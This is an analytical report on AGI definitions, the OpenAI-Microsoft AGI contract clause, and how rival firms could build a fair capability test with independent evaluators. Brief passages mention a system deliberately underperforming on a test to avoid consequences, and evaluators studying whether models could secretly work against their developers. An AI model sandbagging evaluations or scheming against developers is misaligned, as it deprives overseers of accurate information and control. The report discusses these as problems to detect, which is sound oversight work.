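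The fifth property concerns how many copies of a model can run on the hardware used to train it, and how fast they work. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. Running a million copies would require each processor to handle about ten at once, which is plausible because AI chips normally process many requests together. Each copy may be fast enough if Amodei means reading speed, but not if he means the speed of completing tasks. Models can read a page about 60 times as fast as a person, but METR finds that they usually finish its software tasks only several times faster than professionals do.

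Cooperation is the requirement furthest from anything people have tried. In the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, one Claude had 60 others vet its ideas. Sixty agents can form 1,770 pairs, but a million can form about 500 billion, so a million copies couldn't all consult one another. They would need something like the departments and managers of a large organization, and an attempt with 60 agents and one coordinator is little evidence of how well that would work.

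### Whether the definition is any clearer

Amodei's definition is about 350 words long, while the one in OpenAI's charter is 11. The extra detail is useful because it excludes a brilliant chatbot that can't use a computer and a system so expensive that its owner can run only one copy. The charter's definition leaves unclear whether the second system would qualify.

Without its definition, "powerful AI" is a vaguer term than "AGI". Every chatbot is powerful compared with the software of 2015, and someone who reads "powerful AI" in a headline wouldn't know that Amodei's definition compares the system to Nobel Prize winners. The word "general" in "AGI" at least indicates that the system isn't narrow. Amodei's term therefore depends on its definition for clarity, and people often quote the term without it.

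Applying Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" still requires the kinds of choices that defining AGI does. The system must be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". If we compare it with one actual winner, such as a biologist, the test may be too easy. Most biologists are only ordinary at programming, engineering and mathematics, so a system could beat this one in four of the five named fields without being good at biology. Today's best models probably pass that test already. Amodei surely means something closer to requiring the system to beat a top biologist at biology, a top engineer at engineering and a great novelist at writing. But then the "winner" is a composite of several people, like the median skilled adult in DeepMind's levels.

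The list of fields is also ambiguous because it ends in "etc." A system that surpasses the best people in mathematics, programming and engineering does so in three of the five named fields, which is most of them. If "etc." includes law and medicine, the count is three of seven, and the system doesn't qualify.

This would probably not trouble Amodei. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he says he wants to assume a definition for the purposes of the essay, "even though there is room for disagreement on this". He needed readers to picture the same kind of machine while he discussed its effects, and the six properties serve that purpose well. The difficulties appear when someone uses the properties as a test, but he didn't offer them as one.

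### Whether the term is harder to sell

"Powerful AI" doesn't imply a machine with a human mind, so it gives a company less to announce. But Amodei's summary of it works as a slogan, whether or not he intended one, and suggests something more exciting than "AGI" does. Fortune (2026) simplified the summary when it told readers to imagine a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Amodei described people much more capable than any prizewinner, and he was writing about danger.

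Some readers think only the name has changed. e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*, a friendly commentary, calls the idea "quite similar" to AGI. Arena Magazine disputes Amodei's reason for the change. It argues that hardly anyone outside the AI community associates "AGI" with science fiction, while nearly everyone outside it would think his own definition sounds like science fiction. This was a good point in 2024, but it is weaker now that an AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The millions of fast, cooperating copies in his definition do still sound like fiction.

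Anthropic went public in November 2026, which makes its choice of words look more self-interested. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) accuses the company of making pious claims about averting an AI apocalypse while its trillion-dollar share offering helps to bring one closer. d'Ancona is criticizing Anthropic's conduct, but the complaint is easy to extend to its vocabulary. Amodei can criticize rivals for hyping AGI while he describes something more impressive, and if it fails to appear, he can say that he never promised AGI. On this view, he equivocates by dropping the term "AGI" while keeping the excitement attached to it.

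The best reply to the charge of retreat is that Amodei made his claims harder to defend, which people who retreat don't usually do. He set a higher bar than most definitions of AGI do, attached possible dates to it, and repeated the same six properties 15 months later, so anyone can compare them with existing systems. This reply works better for his essays than for his interviews, in which the standard has shifted between Nobel Prize winners and "almost all humans".

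The Riemann proof is a small test of the marketing theory. Alpöge announced it the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said the obvious cynical explanation was false. Marcus noted that the news barely moved the share price after hours, and quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the problem doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. Investors apparently didn't take excellence in one of Amodei's five fields as a sign that powerful AI had arrived.

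### The rival terms

Sam Altman has had doubts about the term "AGI" since at least February 2025, when he called it "weakly defined" in a blog post, *Three Observations*. He added in a footnote that his use of it wasn't meant to reinterpret OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. That August he told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term", because different companies and people define it differently. He thought the continuing growth in what models can do was what mattered. This is almost exactly Amodei's view, but Altman proposed no replacement, and OpenAI was still welcoming people to the "AGI era" a year later.

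Toner thinks people mostly use "AGI" either to predict that everything will change at some point or to say that AI still has a long way to go. For the prediction, she would instead name the event that is supposed to cause the change.

One of her candidates is fully automated AI research, which might let AI improve itself very quickly. It is a good warning sign because companies can observe how much of the work their staff still do, and Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. But a company that automated 99% of its research and kept one person to approve the results could truthfully say that its research wasn't fully automated.

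Another is AI that adapts as well as people do, which could cause huge and permanent job losses. Knowing whether AI can do this would be more useful to workers than knowing its score on today's tasks, because if it can't, they could move to new jobs it hasn't learned. But this is no easier to test than AGI, because someone has to choose which people to compare the AI with and which unfamiliar jobs to test it on.

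Self-sufficient AI could keep operating without humans because it would no longer need them to supply its energy or chips. This is the most clearly defined of the milestones Toner lists, but it is a poor warning sign because people might no longer be able to respond by the time anyone confirmed it. She also mentions AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, but there is no accepted test for this.

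Toner accepts the term "superintelligence", roughly AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways, for claiming that AI has far to go. A reader of her essay replied that misleading definitions of the word had already begun to appear. Its meaning may become unclear first in mathematics, if Yates is right that machines have overtaken us there. Toner also suggests describing vivid events, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year. That milestone would be unambiguous, but it would come too late to guide most decisions.

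Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, propose the term "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI) for a system that could learn to outdo people at every important task people can do, and could also take on tasks that people can't do. They say a useful definition must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and argue that each existing definition of AGI fails at least one of these standards.

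SAI has trouble meeting the same standard. Its list of important tasks also keeps growing, and somebody has to decide which tasks are important. Goldfeder and colleagues would answer that testers can measure how fast a system learns something new. But their definition sets no minimum speed, so a system that learned very slowly could still qualify. The name also seems unlikely to reduce hype, since it begins with "Superhuman".

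They use SAI mainly to argue that AI should specialize, since a system that focuses on fewer tasks can do them better. The mathematical results of 2026 are mixed evidence for this. Fable 5, a general model that also writes code and business plans, found the Jacobian counterexample, but the Riemann proof depended on Lean and mathlib, which are specialized tools.

### Choosing a term for a purpose

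| Purpose | Suitable term | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting what a company has claimed | AGI, with that company's definition | the company may not have given one |
| Describing systems that aren't narrow | general-purpose AI | it sounds almost the same as AGI |
| Imagining the effects on science or national security | powerful AI, with its six properties | the name means little without them |
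| Warning that AI may soon improve itself | fully automated AI research | leaves out nearly complete automation |
| Forecasting permanent job losses | AI as adaptable as people | needs a reference group and a set of new jobs |
| Asking whether AI could do without people | self-sufficient AI | confirmation may come too late |
| Saying that progress is far from its limit | superintelligence | becomes ambiguous as systems approach it |
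| Directing research towards fast learning | Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | sets no speed and doesn't define "important" |

"Powerful AI" is a better term than "AGI" for the purpose Amodei gave it. An official planning for his "country of geniuses" needs to know how many geniuses there would be, how fast they would work and whether they could cooperate, and most definitions of AGI leave all of this out. The official would still need narrower thresholds, like those in Anthropic's safety policy, to decide whether to restrict a particular model.

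A contract could not safely make a payment depend on any of these terms. Two companies that replaced "AGI" with "powerful AI" would still have to agree on which fields are relevant, which prizewinners the system must outperform, and who judges the quality of its novels.

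## When two companies had to agree: the AGI clause of OpenAI and Microsoft

For nearly seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that depended on AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but those rights did not extend to AGI. The companies changed how they would decide whether AGI had arrived, and in April 2026 they changed the deal so that it no longer depended on AGI.

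| Version | Who decided | By what measure | Who gained from a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | better than people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI |
| 2023, as reported | unclear | ability to generate about $100 billion in profits, perhaps as an extra condition | OpenAI, once it could pay its early investors in full |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | a definition the companies didn't publish | OpenAI, but by less |
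| April 2026 | nobody | fixed dates and a cap on payments | no longer applies |

### A decision for OpenAI's board

OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to sell control of the AGI it was trying to build. In July 2019 it announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement from that announcement to its end.

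The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement uses the definition in OpenAI's charter, reworded in the singular. OpenAI wrote that definition for a mission statement, and it doesn't specify any tasks, reference group or test.

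VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI* reported that the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had "attained AGI". Microsoft's licences would not cover a system the directors judged to be AGI. According to Heise's *General artificial intelligence*, the clause was meant to prevent Microsoft from misusing AGI. A nonprofit board is a reasonable choice to guard a dangerous technology, but a poor one to settle a commercial question in which its own company has a stake. If the board decided that OpenAI had attained AGI, the company could keep its most valuable system or sell it to somebody else.

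Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. By OpenAI's explanation, it would have lost access only to AGI, so it might still have received a later, cheaper model that fell short of AGI. Futurism, relying on the Wall Street Journal, says the whole partnership would have ended and Microsoft would have lost access to all of OpenAI's future products.

Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration of AGI. Microsoft had a lot to lose. It had invested more than $13 billion by 2023, and in May 2026 one of its executives put the total revenue from the relationship at only about $9.5 billion (Quartz, 2026). The board could also have declared AGI too late, because OpenAI relied on Microsoft's money and computers and so had a reason to put off a declaration that would upset Microsoft.

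Outsiders could dispute the board's judgment too. Musk argued in 2024 that GPT-4 could already be viewed as AGI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*. If the board had agreed, Microsoft would have been building its products on a model it had no licence for. But GPT-4 clearly didn't meet the contract's definition, since it could do very few jobs on its own.

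### The $100 billion condition

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a more measurable definition of AGI. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only once its systems had the "ability to generate" all the profit that its first backers, including Microsoft, were entitled to. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave investors.

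The condition makes sense as a financial term. OpenAI capped its early investors' returns at the time, and the condition let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI could pay those returns in full. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI.

It works much less well as a test of AGI, and reports differ on what it requires. Heise describes a model that "generates" the profit, which accountants could check, while an "ability to generate" it would have to be forecast. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the profits as an addition to the charter's wording, so a system would have to satisfy both. Three hypothetical systems show how these differences change the result.

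| System | Has earned $100 billion | Could earn $100 billion | Could earn it, and beats people at most valuable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs profitable drugs and can do nothing else | passes | passes | fails |
| Does nearly every job, but its owner gives it away | fails | probably passes | probably passes |
| Does nearly every job, but rivals sell equally good systems cheaply | fails | fails | fails |

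The drug designer is narrow AI, so excluding it requires adding the charter's wording to the profit measure. That wording brings back all the problems the profit figure was supposed to avoid. The free system probably passes if the ability to earn the profit is enough, though someone would have to estimate how many people would pay to use it.

The third system fails because of its competitors. Suppose customers would pay $150 billion for it over several years, and it costs $50 billion to build and run, leaving $100 billion in profit. If a rival's product forces the system's owner to halve the price and sales don't grow, revenue falls to $75 billion and profit to $25 billion. The system then no longer counts as AGI, even though its abilities haven't changed.

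Waiting for actual profits would avoid the guesswork but could take many years. Heise reported an expected loss of about $5 billion for 2024, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. If the company made $20 billion a year from then on, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2033, or later if earlier losses were subtracted. OpenAI could also bring the date forward by cutting its research budget, which would raise profits without making its AI more capable.

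This condition may never have replaced the board's judgment. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get* summarizes a later report that Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they could soon declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it, and Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. Yet OpenAI was losing billions and was nowhere near having earned $100 billion in profits. The executives may have been relying on the word "ability", or the board may have kept a separate power to declare AGI under the 2019 definition. Fortune's account favours the second explanation, because it describes OpenAI alone as able to decide until October 2025.

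### A panel without known members

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. The companies also made less of their agreement depend on whether AGI had been reached.

| Microsoft's right | If the panel verified AGI | If it never did |
|---|---|---|
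| Exclusive rights to the technology, and to host the interface through which other software uses it | ended | no separate end date announced |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | ended | no end date announced |
| Access to confidential research methods | ended | ended after 2030 |
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | continued through 2032 | continued through 2032 |

The change in the last row removed Microsoft's worst risk, since OpenAI could no longer cut it off from new models by declaring AGI. A finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would still have cost Microsoft money by ending its share of OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts that share at 20%. But Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so for every $20 that OpenAI no longer had to pay, Microsoft would still have a claim to about $5 through its shares.

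Microsoft even had a little to gain from a declaration. Until OpenAI declared AGI, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology to develop its own AGI only within limits on computing power. The limits were well above what companies used to train the leading models of 2025, so they probably didn't matter much at first.

The companies didn't announce who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see or what would happen if they disagreed. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had named no panel members and published no criteria, and that in a joint podcast Altman and Nadella showed no sign of a shared definition. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* also asked who would be on the panel, but called AGI a "formal, technical milestone" that requires thinking across domains and learning independently.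 Nothing in the announcement supports those requirements.

The companies don't seem to have ever answered these questions in public. In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it were unchanged. So the contract had a definition, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it was the 2019 sentence, the profit condition or something else. The companies also didn't name any panel members in the statement.

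The companies may have appointed a panel privately, or seen no need for one before OpenAI declared AGI. Waiting would have been risky, because by then each side would have known which experts were likely to favour it. Altman was willing to put off defining terms in other cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that he and OpenAI's chief scientist wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point. A company can put off defining its own goals, but a partner whose payments depend on the definition would want to know it in advance.

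Even so, an expert panel could have decided some cases without an exact threshold. Suppose the agreement had still been in force in September 2026 and OpenAI had formally declared that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. A panel using the 2019 wording should have said no, because Astra matched professionals on only about 21% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and couldn't do physical work. The panel would have found it much harder to judge a system that completed 55% of such projects and had a robot body that was good at some trades.

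### Fixed dates instead of a verdict

On the day of the joint statement, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing. Amazon would sell a service built on OpenAI's models that was "stateful", meaning it kept track of earlier requests. The joint statement reserved "stateless" access, in which each request is handled separately, for Microsoft's cloud. The companies were now dividing their market by a technical distinction that was unrelated to AGI and that engineers could check.

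Amazon's investment in OpenAI may also have had an AGI clause. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of the money would depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock market listing. *Filings* (2026), an account of the investment documents, describes a "Mandatory Funding Event" after which Amazon would have five business days to buy its remaining shares. The public version of the documents conceals what the event is.

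Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites a Financial Times report of July 31 that Amazon had invested the full amount. The investment doesn't show that OpenAI had reached the milestone, because Amazon could buy the shares at any time.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again on April 27, 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that, in return, Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products.

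The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, interpreted it the same way. Greg Brockman effectively confirmed this in September, when he told reporters that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract.

Under the new terms, OpenAI can't end the payments early by declaring AGI, and Microsoft can't collect them beyond 2030 by denying that AGI has arrived. GeekWire cites a report that the payments are capped at $38 billion. At 20% of revenue, OpenAI would reach the cap after taking in $190 billion. The companies could still argue about which sales count, but auditors and courts routinely deal with such disputes.

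A date is less able to serve the clause's original purpose. In 2019, OpenAI's board could have kept AGI from Microsoft, but now Microsoft can use OpenAI's models through 2032, however capable they become. The October 2025 agreement at least required "appropriate safety guardrails" for models beyond AGI. The short April announcement doesn't mention these guardrails, though they may remain in the contract.

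### Why the companies dropped the clause

One explanation is that nobody had a workable test. The companies started with a sentence from a charter, reportedly added a profit figure and then turned to a panel, which suggests that none of these satisfied them for long. Their chief executives disagreed about whether AGI was achievable. The companies also said the April agreement offered "greater predictability", which a contract can't provide if it depends on an undefined event.

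The other explanation is that the companies would have dropped the clause anyway for commercial reasons. If the lack of a test had been the only problem, they could have replaced AGI with a date and kept Microsoft's exclusivity. Instead they ended the exclusivity immediately. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, and the April agreement seemed to Foley to be Microsoft's official approval of what was already happening.

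Microsoft had its own reasons to loosen the arrangement. Foley's colleague David Berry thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI while working more with Anthropic, in which it had invested $5 billion. Another colleague, Wes Miller, expected the change to distract regulators concerned about customers being locked in to Microsoft. Microsoft also had more to gain from OpenAI's growth than from the revenue share alone. OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. That is more than seven times the reported cap, though the orders are sales before costs, spread over several years.

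Commercial pressure explains the end of exclusivity better than it explains the change to the revenue share. OpenAI could have started selling through Amazon while still paying Microsoft until a panel verified AGI. The lack of a known test would have made those payments hard to value, which probably gave both companies a reason to prefer a fixed end date. But even with a perfect test, they could not have predicted when a system would pass it and the payments would stop.

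The public record therefore supports the commercial explanation for most of the change, though the lack of a test probably contributed. Neither company has said that it dropped the clause because AGI couldn't be tested. No public evidence shows that they tried and failed to write detailed criteria, or that the panel ever examined a system. The end of the clause is weak evidence that two companies can't agree on a test for AGI, because these two may never have seriously tried.

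## Designing a test that rival companies would accept

OpenAI and Microsoft were partners, and in nearly seven years they never published a test for AGI. Rivals trust each other less, but they could still agree on a test if they settled the awkward questions before either side knew which answers would help it. They would have to do six things, in this order:

1. State the decision that the test serves.
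2. Fix the terms of comparison.
3. Commission private tasks, and have people do them too.
4. Set the pass rule before anyone tests a system.
5. Name an adjudicator, the person or body that decides whether a system has passed, with no stake in the answer.
6. Say who may revise the test, and when a revision takes effect.

A company can bend any of these steps in its own favour, so the agreement also has to make bending easy to spot.

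### A bet between two opponents

Two people who disagree about AI have already taken most of these steps. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus, the sceptic, staked $2,000 that it wouldn't, and Brundage staked $20,000 that it would. At those odds, someone taking Brundage's side needs to be right ten times out of eleven to break even. However, both men promised to donate their own stake to charity whoever won, so the winner gains little beyond the choice of charity.

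| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film, jokes and plot twists included; do the same with a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn a new video game within hours |
| Experts | write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The best people alive | write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

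A system that can do the first six tasks still needs two of the last four, which puts the pass mark far above what a typical adult could do. The bet leaves out physical work. It allows some tailoring of a system to a task, but not ten separate systems. The suggested limit for each task is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A panel of judges that both men accept will decide the outcome, and the decision may take months.

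Even so, they had to clarify the terms after signing, adding that the obituaries should match those in the New York Times. Daniel Litt, a mathematician, raised concerns about the proof task, and the revised version requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas. Even a system that could handle 95% of such papers would get all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The revision also limits how much extra reading a paper may require, but the page limit is listed as "TBA".

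Tasks that nobody has tried are harder to judge. Marcus and Brundage don't want a task to count as a failure merely because no company expected to make money from it, so the judges may have to guess what a system could have done. OpenAI and Microsoft's criterion, the "ability to generate" profits, required the same kind of guess.

The bet is good evidence that opponents can agree on a test in advance. It is weaker evidence about companies, which would have billions of dollars at stake and lawyers to dispute terms such as "Oscar-calibre". Still, the AGI Society notes that Marcus pointed to the bet's ten tasks when he answered Jensen Huang's announcement, so at least one side of that argument had a published standard.

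### Checking the definition before using it

Before two companies build a test on a definition, they can check whether the definition is fit for the job. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, a business researcher in Mexico, offers a procedure for this. It rates a definition high, partial or low on five criteria:

- **Testability:** could independent people run a test and agree on the result?
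- **Breadth:** does the definition require ability in many different fields, which nobody can swap after seeing the scores?
- **Autonomy:** does it say whether the system must act on its own or may wait for prompts?
- **Comparison:** does it say precisely whom or what the system must match?
- **Stability:** does the same rule give comparable results over time?

Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements the procedure is meant to expose. A separate audit then records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who can change it. The audit isn't scored either, since a definition isn't false just because its author profits from it.

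| Definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Matches people at most cognitive tasks" | partial | low | low | low | low |
| OpenAI's charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| DeepMind's levels | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Chollet, with the ARC tests | high | high | partial | high | partial |

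The audit finds that OpenAI, which has a stake in the outcome, wrote its charter's definition of AGI, appointed nobody to certify when it has been met, and disclosed no procedure for changing it. It also finds that OpenAI could gain from either verdict, because declaring AGI early helps it raise money and declaring it late helps it with regulators.

Aguilera Briones then tried the procedure on a claim common between 2023 and 2025, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim could meet the loosest definition in the table. Under the charter, the result was indeterminate without evidence about jobs. The systems rated "Emerging" on DeepMind's levels, and the claim did not meet the last two definitions. It sounds strong because it takes its comparison with a well-educated adult from a definition that requires ability across the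 full range of cognitive tasks, but counts only the tasks where the systems do better. Aguilera Briones does not call such a claim false, but concludes that nobody can judge it until its author says which definition applies.

These results are dated because they rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did the scoring, and admits that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ratings. Others might well disagree with the "high" that the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues gets for testability, since they expect different graders to reach different scores, or with its "high" for comparison, since they never tested a sample of well-educated adults. The audit questions are more useful to two companies than the ratings, because most of the answers are facts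 that either side can look up.

### The decision and the terms

Suppose two rival companies, Alder and Birch, agree that once either company's system can do remote professional work as well as people can, its maker will stop selling it for 90 days while outsiders inspect it. The test therefore doesn't need robots, and it should run the system in the harness that customers get. Passing would cost the maker 90 days of sales, so the companies have to watch for a system that does worse in the test than it does for customers. If passing earned a payment, they would have to worry about inflated scores instead.

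A company gains from leaving the test's purpose unstated, because it can then tell investors that a pass means AGI has arrived and tell regulators that the test was only a benchmark. Anyone who compares the two statements can catch this. Stating the purpose also makes clear which mistake is worse. Aguilera Briones points out that a threshold meant to trigger protection early can tolerate false alarms, but a company that owes money if the test is passed would not accept them.

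Companies have more room to tilt the terms of comparison in their own favour, and real rivals know which fields would help them. OpenAI's model leads on GDPx and Anthropic's on Epoch's tasks, so the two companies would probably propose different lists. Alder and Birch could each propose 20 fields and let a lottery draw five from each list. Each should also publish both companies' current scores under the terms it proposes, so that any advantage is visible. For example, Alder's terms might raise its own score by 15 points and Birch's by two.

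### Tasks that nobody has practised

The companies can keep the tasks out of training data by having outside experts write them after each company has deposited a fixed copy of its system with the adjudicator. DeepMind's proposal also includes private test items and an independent check, but the timing adds a safeguard, because a company can't train the copy it has already handed over.

The system could still have practised the type of task beforehand. To detect this, the adjudicator can ask a second team, which hasn't seen the first team's work, to write 50 more tasks in the same fields. If the system does much worse on those, it has probably learned the format of the first set. But with 200 tasks in the main set, a drop of less than about 15 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance.

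Testing people and the machine under the same conditions, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, isn't enough, because the result also depends on who the people are and how hard they try. A company that wants to pass would benefit from tired or badly paid people who give up early, and one that wants to fail would prefer top specialists. The adjudicator should therefore hire the participants and publish their pay, the time limits and the share who didn't finish. The last figure matters because unfinished tasks can greatly lower the human average, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

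Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, wants repeatable tests as well as access for evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Publishing the tasks would let others repeat a test, but the tasks would no longer be private. A large private pool of tasks mostly solves this problem, because the adjudicator can draw a random sample for each test and draw another if somebody disputes the result.

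### A pass rule, with numbers

For each task, Alder and Birch could have judges compare the machine's work with a professional's and pick the better one, without knowing which is which. The adjudicator would choose the professional at random from people qualified in that field. A system exactly as good as those professionals would win about half the time, so the 50% mark has a meaning that a figure like 80% of a list doesn't have.

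With 200 independent tasks and a measured win rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.069

or about 7 points either way. The system's true rate, meaning its rate over all the tasks the experts might have written, could easily be 44% or 56%. So a simple rule that 100 wins are enough will pass some systems that are worse than the professionals. Requiring 114 wins, which puts the whole margin above 50%, nearly stops that but fails many systems that are better.

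A third rule covers close results. The system passes with 114 wins or more and fails with 86 or fewer. With a score in between, it takes another 600 tasks and passes if it wins more than half of all 800.

| True win rate | Chance of passing: 100 wins | Chance of passing: 114 wins | Chance of passing: second round for near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 22% | under 1% | 4% |
| 50% | 53% | 3% | 49% |
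| 55% | 93% | 31% | over 99% |
| 60% | over 99% | 83% | over 99% |

No rule helps much with a system exactly at the threshold, which has a nearly even chance of passing under the first and third rules. But the second round sorts systems a few points away from it far more accurately, and it isn't expensive. At the Remote Labor Index's average of $633 a project, the professionals' work for all 800 tasks would cost about $506,000, and finding 800 good tasks would be harder than paying for that work.

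These figures hold only if the tasks are independent. If the experts wrote them in groups of five for the same imaginary client, a system that misunderstood the client might lose all five. With a correlation of 0.25 within each group, 200 tasks provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 10 points.

Alder and Birch may also want a minimum for each field, so that excellent programming can't make up for very poor legal work. With ten fields of 20 tasks, the margin of error in each field is about 22 percentage points. If they required ten wins in every field, a system with a true win rate of 60% in each would still fail about three times in four, because it would probably fall short by chance in at least one. A minimum of six wins works much better, because the same system would pass 98% of the time, while one that could win only a tenth of its legal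 tasks would meet the legal minimum about once in 90 attempts.

The easiest way to get around a pass rule is to retake the test until the system passes. Under the first rule, a system with a true rate of 47% has a better than even chance of passing at least once in three attempts with fresh tasks. The adjudicator should publish every attempt, including those a company abandons, and the agreement should set a minimum wait between attempts. Depositing a dated copy of the rule before the first test would reveal any later change to the pass mark.

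### Judges inside the companies

An adjudicator needs access to the systems, and two leading companies began giving it to outsiders in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had employee-like access. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The team has six people. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

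A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects from the assessors' side.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | risks, including those from AI that speeds up AI research | six people with employee-like access |
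| Apollo Research at OpenAI | whether models could secretly work against their developers | six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | free to set priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | the internal workings of models during training | findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

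Sam Altman promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he thinks the four evaluators are good choices. He has doubts about Goodfire's role, which looks to him like contract work.

He also quotes the terms Apollo negotiated. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Alder and Birch could copy that last term, since it lets readers see where a company has blocked the evidence.

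These evaluators study safety, and none of the projects is a test for AGI. The results of a test of ability would be easier to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how Anthropic does research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. Publishing how often judges preferred a machine's legal brief to a lawyer's would reveal much less.

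Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR can't do the job. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end the arrangement when it likes. METR's November reports weaken the charge of partiality, because in them METR openly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own risk threshold, but they don't resolve the problem of revocable access. Rivals could deal with that by appointing the adjudicator for a fixed term, paying in advance through a shared fund, and counting a withdrawal of access as whichever verdict the company was trying to avoid.

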